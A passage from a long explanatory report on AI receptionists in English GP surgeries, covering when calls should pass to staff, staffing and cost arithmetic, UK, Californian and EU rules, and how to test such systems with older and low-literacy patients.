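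Two of the four surgeries Healthwatch describes still use their systems. One bought its system because difficulty getting through by phone was patients' top complaint in every survey. Healthwatch told the surgery it thought buying it was a bad idea, but now reports that the system is going well. The other, in Barnsley, has used one longer than any other surgery Healthwatch found. Staff morale there "went through the floor" at first, and the local accent caused real problems. The manager wanted to stop, but six months in she said she would do it again.

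A Sheffield surgery tried a system and turned it off because it did not work for patients. The fourth surgery brought in EMMA because it was losing receptionists faster than it could replace them. Patients who could not use EMMA began arriving before the doors opened at eight and took the same-day appointments while callers were still answering EMMA's questions. Callers accused the patients who came in person of queue jumping, and aggression towards the receptionists rose sharply. The surgery then stopped taking same-day bookings in person.

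That was meant to be fair to callers, but it closed the only route that had been working for people who could not manage the phone. The surgery has since turned EMMA off and is still short of staff.

Healthwatch attributes the difference between surgeries largely to how much work each one put into the system. Someone has to read what the system produces, report mistakes to the supplier and check that the changes worked, which Healthwatch estimates is a full-time job. This explanation is plausible, but four surgeries are too few to rule out others, such as differences in their patients' ages or accents. A surgery that buys a system because it is short of staff is unlikely to have anyone free to look after it.

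Many patients, especially younger ones, told the watchdog that they much preferred the new system. They could ring at any time of day, say what they needed and get on with other things until somebody replied. One woman who works with Healthwatch said she would rather not talk to anybody, as long as a real person dealt with her request. A good fallback can keep these benefits for them.

### What should trigger a handover

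The table compares unsafe and safer ways for a phone agent to respond when a call starts to go wrong.

| What happens | Unsafe response | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| The caller asks for a person | The agent offers to help instead and transfers only after several requests | One request in any words, or one key press, starts the transfer |
| The agent keeps misunderstanding | It repeats the question, then asks the caller to spell the answer | It transfers after two failed attempts at the same question |
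| The caller mentions a red flag | It adds the symptom to a written request, or says to ring 999 and ends the call | It gives the emergency advice at once, stays on the line and alerts staff |
| The caller is crying or in severe pain | It carries on with its questions | It stops asking and transfers |
| The caller says nothing | It hangs up | It repeats the question once, then transfers |
| The caller has no smartphone | It texts a link | It carries on by voice or transfers |

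There seem to be no trials comparing these responses. The argument for the safer ones rests on failures patients have reported and the consequences of each kind of mistake. An unnecessary transfer takes a few minutes of a receptionist's time, while a missed one can leave a seriously ill person without help.

Many surgeries could make some of these changes without buying anything. Suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that each surgery can set how many times a caller must ask for a person. Some clinicians think once should be enough. Surgeries can also choose phrases that transfer a caller immediately, such as a request for reception or "the surgery asked me to ring back". Pressing a key is more dependable because it does not rely on speech recognition, but some callers, such as the woman who rang EMMA after her stroke, would struggle to do it. If the system also transfers callers who stay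 silent, those who can neither speak clearly nor press a key can still reach a person.

Choosing how many misunderstandings to allow involves a trade-off. Suppose a call has ten questions, and the software misunderstands 5% of answers from most callers but 30% from callers with a strong accent. If every attempt is independent, the rule determines how many callers reach a person:

| Transfer after | Most callers transferred | Callers with a strong accent transferred |
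|---|---|---|
| One failed attempt | 40% | 97% |
| Two failed attempts at the same question | 2.5% | 61% |
| Three failed attempts at the same question | 0.1% | 24% |

The two-attempt rule transfers most callers who are struggling and sends few people to reception unnecessarily. With three attempts, about three-quarters of the callers with strong accents would stay with the agent, and they would typically repeat about three of their ten answers. Real transfer rates would probably be higher, since software that mishears a surname once is likely to mishear it again. The count of failed attempts should also carry over between calls. One patient in South Yorkshire rang four times without getting her answers understood, and software that reset the count on each call would not have detected the problem.

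Healthwatch Doncaster also describes a woman who phoned because the app had nothing available for a week and her problem could not wait. The agent repeated the same questions without understanding her answers, until she was crying as well as in severe pain. Once it had her symptoms, it directed her to A&E, and she ended the call. The advice may have been right, but nobody at the surgery had a reason to check whether she went. If the agent had transferred her after the second misunderstanding, she would have spoken to a person much earlier.

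If Doreen says that her chest is tight and the pain has reached her arm, which are red flags, the agent should tell her to call an ambulance before it does anything else, so that she doesn't spend the next few minutes in a surgery's phone queue. But some callers will not dial 999 because they don't want to make a fuss, and a receptionist or nurse who joins the call can persuade them or ring for them.

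Distress is harder for software to detect. A system that converts speech to text may lose the sound of crying, so it may have to rely on phrases such as "I can't bear it". Healthwatch Doncaster's guide tells surgeries to ask suppliers how their system responds to a caller who is crying.

A silent caller may be thinking, may not have heard the question or may have collapsed. Some silent calls will be accidental, but a receptionist can deal with those in seconds.

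Suppliers told the watchdog that callers who mention having no smartphone or internet are not automatically put through to a person. A surgery can change this, but most had never thought to check. The agent should ask whether the caller can open a link before sending one. It can also check whether the number begins with 07, as UK mobile numbers do, because a text to a landline will not open a web page.

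A link can also send patients back to a form that has just told them to phone. To stop patients from submitting emergencies online, NHS England suggests that practices put a notice on their forms asking patients with urgent problems to phone or visit. If an AI receptionist answers the call and texts the patient a link to the form, the patient returns to it without having spoken to a member of staff.

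### Who answers, and how soon

Transferred calls are unsafe if they go to the back of the ordinary queue or to a voicemail box that staff check at lunchtime. The callers have already spent several minutes struggling with the software, and the day's appointments may be going to other people while they wait. It is safer to give them the place in the queue they would have had if a person had answered first. The surgery could also hold back a few same-day appointments for them. A receptionist can take most of these calls, but those with a red flag should go to a nurse or doctor, or to a receptionist who can interrupt one.

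England's rules on response times are of limited help when a call breaks down. According to NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2026/27*, practices must deal with clinically urgent requests on the same day and tell other patients the next steps by the end of the next working day. The practice decides which requests are urgent, but only once someone has understood them. A call that broke down could be about anything, so it is safer to treat it as urgent until a member of staff knows otherwise.

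Staff should probably answer red-flag calls at once and others within a few minutes, with the option of a call back. Patients who fear scams may not answer an unknown number, so the agent should say roughly when the call will come and what number will appear. Patients with a poor memory may do better staying on the line.

### What staff need to know

In the worst handovers, staff receive no information and the patient has to start again. This is tiring for anyone and may be impossible for someone who is short of breath. A polished summary can also be risky, because staff may trust it even when it is wrong.

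Gyberg, Nygren and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety practices in an innovative digital landscape*, interviewed ten staff at a Swedish public service that handles about 50,000 digital consultations a year. Patients answered automated questions before a video meeting with a clinician. Staff could find it hard to tell the patient's words from the software's built-in wording in the resulting summary. Patients could not go back and change an answer, so misreading one question could lead to an unreliable suggested diagnosis. Staff sometimes found possibilities they had overlooked among the suggestions, but they preferred to read the patient's earlier records and question the patient again.

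A manager had nominated these ten people, and they were using questionnaires, not voice agents. But the difficulty they describe would be worse after a phone call, because the software may also have got the patient's words wrong.

A safer handover separates the patient's words from the software's conclusions and shows what is missing. For Doreen, the receptionist's screen might show her own words, "tight across my chest since this morning". Below that, it would note that the agent could not interpret her answer about breathlessness, had not yet asked about her arm, and was transferring her because of the chest symptom. The gaps need to be written out because a hurried reader could take a blank space to mean "no".

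The receptionist can then start by saying, "You told us your chest feels tight. Is that right?" Doreen does not have to repeat everything and can correct any mistake. The screen should also show any communication need on her record, such as deafness, so that the receptionist knows to speak more slowly or offer another way to communicate.

### When nobody answers or the caller hangs up

A system is unsafe if, when staff do not pick up, it lets the phone ring until the caller gives up or returns the caller to the agent's opening question. In the Swedish service, patients who dropped out of a video meeting after prolonged technical problems sometimes had to go through triage again. Staff there tried to prevent this by phoning patients who could not connect.

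A safer system tells the caller after a minute or two that someone will ring back, and puts the call on a list that a named member of staff has to clear. Calls that the patient ends should go on the same list. If the caller has mentioned a symptom, staff should ring the same day, or within minutes if the symptom was a red flag. The clinic also needs to decide in advance what staff do if the patient does not answer. After a red flag, they might try a second number and then ask the ambulance service to check on the patient. Staff cannot ring back a caller who withheld the number and gave no name, which is a reason for the agent to ask for a phone number early.

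Staff may otherwise never know about these calls. Healthwatch Doncaster points out that when one patient hung up in tears, the surgery counted her call as answered in its figures.

The whole system can also go down. NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) advises practices to seek assurances about reliability, and gives the example of a system that works for 99.9% of core hours. Core hours run from 8am to 6.30pm on weekdays, or about 2,650 hours a year, so that system could still be down for nearly three hours a year. If those hours all fell on one Monday morning, hundreds of patients might be unable to get through. The practice and its two suppliers, one for the phone line and one for the agent, should agree in advance how to redirect calls to the surgery's own phones. Redirecting them may take longer if the practice has moved its number to the AI company, which NHS England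 asks practices to consider carefully before doing.

### Phone numbers that skip the software

The triggers work only after a call has begun to go wrong. A surgery can also put some patients' phone numbers on a bypass list, so that calls from those numbers always go straight to a person. Practice managers told Healthwatch Doncaster that the list was one of the most valuable things they had.

Hardly any patients know it exists. The watchdog has handled complaints about vulnerable people who were already on the list, but nobody had told them or their worried relatives. At some surgeries, patients can join only by email or an online form, even though the list is meant to let them avoid digital systems. Surgeries could let people join by phone or at the desk, and let a relative or carer ask on their behalf. Healthwatch Doncaster says patients' families can already do this.

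A surgery could also have the agent add a number to the list automatically after two failed calls from it, and have a receptionist tell the patient. This would include people who have difficulty reading or speaking but have never mentioned it, without them having to ask to join what some surgeries call the "vulnerable patients list".

The list works by phone number, so it misses a patient who rings from a daughter's mobile or a hospital ward. It also does little for patients who normally cope with the agent. Doreen may order her tablets through it every month and still be unable to make herself understood when she has chest pain.

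### How many staff it takes

Suppose a practice receives 400 calls a day, about as many as Gordon House did. If the agent transfers 20% of them and each transferred call takes a receptionist four minutes, those 80 calls take about 5.3 hours of staff time. That is less than one full-time job, so a manager might reasonably put one person on the phones.

But calls bunch together in the morning. If 40% of the transfers arrive in one hour, staff will have 32 calls and 128 minutes of talking, more than two people can handle in that time. The practice needs at least three people during that hour, and even three won't have much spare capacity. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random and vary in length, and that callers wait until someone answers.

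| People answering | Callers who have to wait | Average wait, all callers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nearly all, as the queue keeps growing | Rises through the hour |
| 3 | 51% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 4 | 21% | 27 seconds |

Even these figures may be too optimistic, since patients tend to ring as soon as the lines open. But staff don't have to take transfers all day. Several could take them between eight and nine and then turn to the written requests, provided one person keeps checking those requests for red flags.

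Staff also have to serve people who come to the desk. Surgeries told Healthwatch Doncaster that after they brought in the system, the phones got quieter and the front desk got busier, so they changed rotas to put more staff downstairs. Counting only phone calls would overstate the saving.

### If reaching a person is easy, why have the software?

If one request is enough to reach a receptionist, many people will make it, and the phone queues may return, as they did at Gordon House. If half of the 400 calls were transferred instead of a fifth, the practice would need 13.3 staff-hours a day and at least six people in the busiest hour. Patients who cannot use the agent would then have to queue behind patients who can.

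The objection also has some force because the systems are expensive. One practice manager told Healthwatch Doncaster that she could employ a full-time member of staff for what her system cost, and would personally prefer to. Another surgery told its patients in writing that its system cost more than a receptionist. Neither practice had cut any reception posts.

How much work the software saves depends as much on how staff handle the written requests as on how many callers transfer. Suppose staff need two minutes to deal with each request instead of four minutes for a call, and the software costs as much as employing one person for 7.5 hours a day. It then frees more staff time than the same money would buy, as long as fewer than about 44% of callers transfer. If staff need three minutes because they have to ring most patients back, it frees less time than that person would provide, even if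 no callers transfer. A surgery may still think the software worthwhile because staff can handle written requests after the morning rush, or because it cannot recruit a receptionist whatever the pay.

Making transfers harder would shorten the queue, but mainly by keeping out the callers who have most trouble making themselves understood. Confident patients would learn what to say, as they did at Gordon House. Under the detection formula, keeping a patient in the software helps only if the software is more likely than staff to recognise an emergency, which is doubtful when it cannot interpret what the patient says.

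It is better to give patients a reason to stay with the agent. The agent can tell them that a person will read their request and when that person will reply, because patients said nobody had explained this to them. It can also let them choose between holding for a receptionist and leaving the request now. Many will probably leave it, since plenty of patients already like doing so. If half of them still ask for a person, the system does not suit the practice's patients.

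Some GPs object to open access more generally. In Pulse's *GP contract changed to require premises and phones remain open*, Grant Ingrams, who leads a committee representing GPs in Leicestershire, argues that an open front door is about patients turning up when they want to, not when they need to. That is a fair worry for a surgery with a limited budget. But the surgery can't help patients it never hears from, and a receptionist can tell callers with minor problems that they can wait.

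### Relatives as the fallback

Many surgeries rely on families to deal with whatever the software cannot. A person quoted in Healthwatch Warwickshire's *GP Online Triage* (2025) described pressure on relatives to "bear the load". This person did not mind helping their parents, who have no mobile phones, but thought the parents were losing their independence and taking less interest in their health as a result.

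Healthwatch Doncaster notes that a relative who rings on a patient's behalf may not know the medical history. A daughter who rings from work cannot see whether her mother is breathless, and may not be free until the surgery is about to close. Patients who live alone, have outlived their families or are afraid of the person who looks after them need a way to contact the surgery that does not rely on a relative or carer.

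Some patients get help from people whose official job is something else. *Remote Access to Primary Care* (Hughes, Rybczynska‐Bunt and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 people who helped patients reach GP practices, including a care home manager, a homeless hostel worker and the organiser of a charity lunch club. Few clinics will have planned for these helpers, but adding a care home's number to the bypass list would be an easy start.

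Relatives are still valuable, particularly when a patient has dementia and cannot describe the symptoms reliably. It is safer for the surgery to let them help if the patient agrees, record that agreement, and speak to the patient as well whenever possible. The surgery should never require patients to have a relative's help to reach a member of staff.

### What England's GP contract requires

Under their contracts, practices must let patients make contact by phone, in person and online throughout core hours. NHS England says that phone and walk-in access has been compulsory since 2004. A practice needs its commissioner's agreement to close its doors or turn off its phones, and it cannot send patients to the 111 helpline instead during the day.

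NHS England's *Standard General Medical Services Contract Variation Notice* (July 2026) adds that practices must not ask a patient to make contact again on another day. An agent that says "all our lines are busy, please try tomorrow" would breach that rule.

The surgery that stopped taking same-day bookings at its desk may have been close to breaking the contract, depending on whether staff still took requests from people who walked in. In his March 2026 answer to Parliament, Kinnock said that face-to-face and phone access must remain and that practices may offer online tools only alongside them. In a later answer, *Health Services* (Kinnock, 2026), he added that receptions should be open so that patients without phones or internet access are not disadvantaged.

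These contract terms do not explicitly require a person to answer the phone. A practice could argue that an AI receptionist provides access by telephone, and a patient could argue that it is a digital service of the kind Kinnock says nobody has to use. NHS England gave clearer guidance in February 2026, advising that AI receptionists should complement other access, not replace it, and that other routes should remain open for people who may struggle with automated systems, including disabled patients and those with language barriers or low digital confidence. But this is advice, and practices still decide whether to buy a system. Healthwatch Doncaster found that local NHS boards cannot order a surgery to use an AI receptionist or to switch one off.

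Patients also need to know what they are entitled to. In his March answer, Kinnock rejected the idea of writing to every pensioner about phone and in-person booking because those services had not changed. He also said there had been no need to assess separately how the change to online access affected digitally excluded patients, because other routes were still available. That reasoning leaves out patients who wrongly believe the other routes have closed.

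NHS England's *General Practice Inclusive Access Routes* describes a pilot in Humber and North Yorkshire that gave practices printed and digital materials explaining the three ways to get in touch. The July contract notice also requires practice leaflets to list every means of contact. These materials will do little for people who cannot read them, so the agent should say at the start of each call how to reach a person.

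Even patients who know about the different routes may not get a choice. In a survey cited in Healthwatch's *How will the new GP contract improve the experience at your local practice?* (2026), 66% of people wanted to choose how they booked, but only 30% said their practice always let them.

### Communication needs and reasonable adjustments

NHS England's *Accessible Information Standard* covers patients with a disability, impairment or sensory loss, and applies to GP practices as well as hospitals. Organisations must ask patients about their communication needs, record those needs, flag them to staff, and share, meet and review them. They must also give people accessible ways to make contact. A practice that already flags a patient as deaf or as having aphasia can therefore put that patient on the bypass list without waiting for a complaint.

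The standard leaves out many of the people who struggle most with online forms. It does not cover people who read poorly for reasons other than disability, and it does not require translation for people who speak little English. The 80-year-old in Kent who has dyslexia and severe arthritis would probably qualify, but Doreen, who left school at 14, would not qualify on the basis of her reading alone. Local services can extend the standard to patients like her, and NHS England says doing so has clear benefits.

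The Equality Act 2010 underlies the standard and requires service providers in Britain to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people at their own expense. The duty is anticipatory, so a surgery has to consider callers with speech or hearing impairments before it switches on an AI receptionist. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, but it would be hard to argue that adding a phone number to an existing list is too much. The duty does not cover a healthy 80-year-old who has no smartphone, so the contract's requirement to keep other routes open is especially important for older patients.

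### California's rules on reaching a person

California requires clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information to tell them so and give clear instructions for contacting a human (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). In a phone call, the AI notice must come at both the start and the end. The rules do not apply if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. Counsel Stack's *California § 1339.75* (2024) lists the section as dating from 2024, with no later amendment.

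Clinical information means information about a patient's health, and the law expressly excludes appointment scheduling and billing. The law would probably cover an agent that asks Doreen about her chest. It would not cover one that only offers her an appointment on Thursday, though a caller who can't get past a booking agent may be just as stuck. The law requires only instructions for reaching a person, so a clinic could apparently comply by reading out a phone number that nobody answers quickly.

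A broader right begins on 1 January 2027, when Californians will be able to ask for a human customer service agent, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. The business must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule the conversation within one business day. The measure appears to be Assembly Bill 1609, which the Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026) promoted partly because delays in reaching a person can affect people's access to medicines and health care.

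An earlier draft of the California bill required businesses to connect customers to a person within five minutes, which Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called too rigid. Scheduled calls let a business spread its work beyond the busiest hour, which would help a surgery too. But a rule written for billing disputes is a poor guide for triage, because a patient with chest pain cannot wait until the next business day.

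It may not reach many clinics. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis defines large private businesses as those with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue, far more than an independent doctor's office earns. The analysis also defines "hospital" separately, so whether clinics that belong to large hospital groups are covered depends on how the final law uses that term.

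## Testing with older and low-literacy patients before and after launch

Gordon House's checks before launch did not reveal that EMMA would fail there, and no single test would have been enough. An accessibility audit detects pale text but not a question that nobody understands. Testing with 15 volunteers would probably reveal the confusing question, but would probably miss a fault that stops one caller in 50.

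### Audits and reading scores

The cheapest checks involve no patients. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). An auditor checks each page against criteria at three levels, A, AA and AAA, and laws mostly require AA. At that level, ordinary text needs a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background, users must be able to double the text size without losing content or functions, and every field needs a label that screen-reading software can find. Users must also be able to switch off or extend most time limits, which would have helped Doreen when she went to the kitchen for her tablets.

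A page that asks "Do you experience dyspnoea on exertion?" in large black letters above two properly labelled buttons can pass WCAG at level AA, although most patients would not know that the question is about getting out of breath. WCAG has a criterion on reading level, but only at AAA, which laws rarely require. W3C warns that even pages that meet AAA will not suit everyone, particularly people with cognitive, language or learning difficulties.

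WCAG 2.2, published in 2023, added criteria against asking for the same information twice and against logins that make people memorise or copy out a code. A site can meet the login criterion by letting patients paste the code, but that doesn't help a patient whose only phone is a landline.

W3C also published a guide to cognitive accessibility in 2021, which recommends plain words, instructions that users don't have to remember, and an easy way to get help from a person. A reviewer using the guide would probably have caught the Klinik Access instructions that disappeared when patients began to type. But the guide is advice and has no pass mark, and a reviewer who knows what "dyspnoea" means has to guess where patients will have trouble.

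Reading-level scores replace some of the guessing with arithmetic. The best known, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of American schooling a text demands:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

In the Oxford trial, the sudden onset of a headache was the detail that should have sent a participant to hospital. A form could ask about this with "Is the pain acute?", which has four words and five syllables and gets a readability score of 0.7, below first grade. "Did the pain come on suddenly?" has six words and eight syllables and scores 2.5, but it is clearer, because doctors use "acute" to mean sudden and many patients will take it to mean severe. Readability scores are useful for finding long sentences in a leaflet, but they are very little help in judging a short question.

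Phone agents are harder to audit this way, because WCAG covers web content and reading scores don't measure how fast the agent speaks or how long it waits for a reply.

### Simulated patients

Developers of conversational agents often test them on simulated patients, with one language model playing the patient while the agent interviews it. They can run hundreds of these conversations at little cost and without harming anyone. They can also set the simulated patient's health literacy, so the method seems ideal for testing how an agent interacts with people who struggle to understand health information.

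In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to test a program that interviews people with depression and recommends an antidepressant. They built 60 patients from American health records and ran 500 conversations. Some patients spoke precisely, giving a drug's name and dose. Others were instructed to sound as if they had limited health literacy, using everyday words, vague quantities and broken sentences, such as calling the same drug a morning pill for the nerves.

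The program had to match each thing the patient mentioned to an entry in a medical vocabulary. Its first choice was right 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient health literacy, 69.6% for the middle group and 47.6% for those with limited literacy. Its drug recommendations also scored lower for the limited group, at 0.48 compared with 0.73 for the proficient group, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

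The researchers could also see where information was lost. Across all patients, the right entry was the program's first choice for 65.9% of the facts and among its top 20 for 80.2%, but the program forwarded only its first choice. Asking patients a question such as "Do you mean your antidepressant?" might recover many of the lost facts. Simulations are good at exposing faults like this, which developers can fix before any patient uses the program.

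It is much less clear that the 47.6% figure applies to real patients. Shawon and colleagues told the model how a person with limited health literacy talks, so the result shows what happens if people talk that way. They acknowledge that they have not compared the conversations with those of real patients, and they plan a trial to do so. A nurse and a psychology graduate sorted conversations by speaking style and mostly recognised the intended styles, which confirms that the model followed its instructions.

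The simulated patients were in some ways easier to interview than real ones. Across their conversations they mentioned 95% of the facts in their profiles at least once, whereas more than half of the opening messages examined in the Oxford trial left out something necessary. They replied to every question and typed their replies, so the test did not include patients hanging up or software mishearing them. The same OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, ran both the patient and the program, which may have helped them understand each other better than a person and a program would. The simulated patients were also unreliable when instructed to be distracted, and 10% of the medical details they then gave were not in their profiles.

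Other teams have checked their simulated patients in much the same way. For *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests AI that explains hospital discharge instructions, two emergency doctors talked to 48 simulated patients and rated whether the patients' language fitted their assigned education and health literacy. For *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students in health informatics rated 100 conversations with simulated users. If a doctor finds a simulated patient convincing, that shows only that the patient matches the doctor's idea of someone with low literacy, which may be inaccurate.

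Because of privacy, researchers rarely have real conversations to compare with simulated ones. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) instead uses actors who play patients for medical students, which it describes as an imperfect standard. It lists the known faults of AI patients, including invented facts, inconsistent characters and unrealistic behaviour. The best evidence on whether simulations predict real use comes from the Oxford trial, where simulated users did not predict the failures that occurred with people.

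A clinic can send an intake or triage product back if it does badly with simulated patients, but a good result justifies only moving on to a test with people.

### Watching patients use it

Even small tests with people are productive. Savolainen and Kujala found problems in Omaolo with only 13 participants that were similar to those an earlier study had found with 350. Their account of how they ran the sessions can also help anyone planning another test, partly because it describes what went wrong.

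The Finnish team found participants through personal contacts and associations that work with these groups. But participants needed their own computers and the skill to use them unaided, which excluded anyone who lacked either. A clinic could recruit in its waiting room, by phone, or at lunch clubs and adult reading classes, then run the sessions on site with equipment it provides. If it recruits through its app or by texting a link, it will reach the patients least likely to have trouble with the intake system.

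Years of schooling and a receptionist's impression are poor guides to a patient's literacy. Self-ratings can also fail for some of the people they are meant to identify. The Finnish team used a 16-question self-rating, and two of the five second-language speakers answered "I don't know" so often that the researchers could not score them.

A short literacy test is better, such as S-TOFHLA, which asks people to fill in words missing from health texts and answer a few questions involving numbers. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), people playing patients took S-TOFHLA, talked to a chatbot or a person about a hospital discharge note, and then took a test on what they had understood. A clinic that collects both scores can see whether people with lower literacy understand less. It should use large print, since poor eyesight can look like poor reading, and test people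 in private. Giving the literacy test at the end avoids tiring or embarrassing people before the main task, but the clinic may then find it has too few poor readers and need to recruit more.

The Finnish sessions were limited to 90 minutes. Participants were supposed to try each program with two invented illnesses, but the researchers dropped the second if the first part had taken more than 40 minutes. Most people still could not finish both illnesses with either program. One or two tasks per session is probably enough. The software's own time limits should stay on, because page timeouts are among the faults testers are looking for.

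Invented illnesses give all participants a comparable task and keep private details out of the study. But a written description also supplies the words to use, as it did in the Oxford trial, and makes the exercise partly a reading test. A researcher can instead read the description aloud and avoid the terms that appear on the form. Testing with patients who have real symptoms is better still. People who have come in for an urgent appointment could try the system while they wait, once a nurse has checked that waiting is safe. Like the people who will use the system after launch, they will be more tired, distracted and anxious than volunteers at home.

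The researcher also has to decide beforehand when to help. In Finland, participants sometimes asked what a word meant, but at home they would have had nobody to ask. A workable rule is to wait until the person says they would give up, write down where that happened, and only then help them carry on.

| What to record | How |
|---|---|
| Finished alone | The request reached the clinic and nobody helped |
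| Finished with help | Who helped, on which question, and after how long |
| Wrong answers | A nurse asks the same questions straight afterwards and compares |
| Gave up | The last question reached, and what the person would have done next |
| Handover | The person asks for a member of staff, and the researcher times how long it takes |
| Understanding | The person explains in their own words what happens now |

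The last row would have caught the woman in Bristol who waited four days for a reply to a form she had not sent.

Ratings of the software should have lower priority in testing, because a high rating may mean only that the alternative is worse. The second-language speakers in Finland were the slowest group, but they gave the programs about 80 on a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Most other scores were below 75. Savolainen and Kujala suggest that the second-language speakers were glad of any service that spared them a phone call in Finnish.

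### How many people to test

Thirteen people can reveal a problem, but they cannot show that it is rare. Suppose 15 patients try a system and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 15 successes in a row is (1 − p)^15. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

Even if there are no failures in a test with 15 people, the system could still fail nearly one patient in five. Ruling out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 59 users with no failures, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 299.

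Insisting on no failures is harsh, though. A system that really fails 1% of patients has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 users without a failure, so nearly half of such systems would flunk. Allowing a failure or two, in exchange for testing more people, makes the verdict fairer:

| Failures allowed | Users needed to rule out 10% | To rule out 5% | To rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
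| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

With 124 users and two failures allowed, the same system with a 1% failure rate would pass 87% of the time. The clinic has to choose the number of users and allowed failures before testing starts. Adding users after a bad result until the system passes invalidates the 95% confidence level.

The clinic also has to decide what counts as a failure and how many it can tolerate. If a patient gets stuck but reaches a receptionist within two minutes, little is lost, and a 5% rate might be tolerable. If a patient's chest pain disappears from the record, even 1% is too many. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take 2,995 users without a failure, far more than a clinic could watch. For dangers that rare, a clinic has to rely on safeguards it can inspect, such as a fixed rule that any mention of chest pain alerts staff, and on what it learns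 after launch.

The calculation assumes that the testers resemble a random sample of the patients concerned. Testing 59 members of a computer club for pensioners would meet the required sample size but provide little evidence about those patients, because club members are probably more used to computers.

### Results for each group

Overall results can hide problems in one group of patients. Suppose a clinic tests 200 people who mirror its patient list, including 20 who are over 80, and four people fail, all of them over 80. The overall failure rate is 2%, but the rate among the over-80s is 20%, and with only 20 people in that group, the true rate could be as high as 40%. Completion rates can also hide differences in how much help patients need. Everyone finished the North Carolina tablet questionnaire, but the vulnerable patients needed help almost seven times as often as the rest.

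Each important group therefore needs its own 59 or 124 people. These groups might include people over 80, people with low scores on a literacy test, people who speak English as a second language, and people with impaired hearing or speech. Patients in two groups can count toward both, but testers also need to look at their results separately.

The clinic should also set a limit on the gap between groups. Otherwise, a system that fails 1% of confident patients and 5% of poor readers might pass the test for each group. If the true success rate in both groups is 90%, the clinic needs about 110 people in each for a good chance of showing that the gap is under ten percentage points, and about 450 in each to show that it is under five. The clinic also needs a minimum standard for every group, since a system that served everyone equally badly would have no gap.

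Testing more groups makes it more likely that a good system will fail in at least one by chance. If it has an 87% chance of passing in each of six groups, and the results are independent, it has only a 44% chance of passing in all six. A clinic can deal with this by retesting once, with new people from the group where the system failed, and accepting the second result.

Receptionists also misunderstand some callers more than others, so an automated system with a small gap between patient groups may be an improvement. Testers can tell only if they also measure the gap at reception, which is the fairest comparison.

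### Running it beside the existing service

A clinic can make that comparison by testing the agent alongside its current service. In one design, patients speak to the agent and then to a receptionist who has not seen the agent's record, and a clinician compares the two accounts. Half the patients should speak to the receptionist first, because patients will tell the story better the second time. In another, the phone system sends calls at random to the agent or to reception, and the clinic compares how many requests reached staff, how long they took and how many urgent cases each route found. Random allocation is closer to real use because callers who quit the agent count against it.

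The main difficulty is that emergencies are rare. If one call in 100 is an emergency, a practice with 400 calls a day would have to send the agent every call for about three weeks to collect 59 emergencies, and for 15 weeks to collect 299. If a fifth of the emergencies involve patients who read poorly, collecting 299 from that group alone would take about 75 weeks, and twice as long if half the calls go to reception. Practices would have to pool their results, though this would mix different accents, settings and staff.

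A service also tends to perform better in a trial than afterwards, because it has support that rarely continues. During the trial, the supplier is attentive, somebody reads every transcript, and reception has spare people to catch mistakes.

### Watching it after launch

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare called for staged rollout and continuous monitoring of new tools in its September 2026 report, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). A staged rollout of AI reception could start with one surgery, or with the afternoon calls, and expand only if results remain good for each patient group.

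Some failures can be detected quickly. If the share of callers over 75 who complete a call drops from 80% to 70%, a clinic has a good chance of detecting it after about 110 of their calls, which might take a busy practice a few days. A rise in missed emergencies takes months to detect. Performance can also change when the clinic has changed nothing, because a supplier can replace the underlying language model overnight. After each update, the clinic should rerun the simulated patients and a fixed set of recorded calls, and after a large update it should also test with people again.

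People who review transcripts will often miss errors that sound plausible. Shawon and colleagues replaced some facts with similar ones, such as "prediabetes" for "diabetes", to see whether reviewers noticed. Two human reviewers agreed at 0.73 overall but at only 0.30 on the altered facts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An AI reviewer did no better. It is more reliable to phone a random sample of patients, including some who hung up, and ask what they meant to say.

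Patients who never ring leave no transcript, but a clinic can look for them by comparing who gets in touch before and after launch. If people over 80 made 12% of all contacts last winter and make 8% this winter, some of them have probably stopped trying. The clinic can't make the same comparison for people who read poorly, because medical records seldom mention literacy. It would have to repeat a small survey with a literacy test every year or so.

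### European and British rules on AI triage

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that triage emergency patients. Providers must test these systems before selling them, against measures and thresholds set in advance. They must also consider effects on vulnerable groups and meet EU accessibility requirements. Together, these rules come close to requiring the kind of testing described here.

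Those duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic that installs a triage agent in autumn 2027 may never have to meet the duties if the design stays much the same.

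Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one standard, on quality management. Europe does not yet have an agreed official method for testing whether a triage system works.

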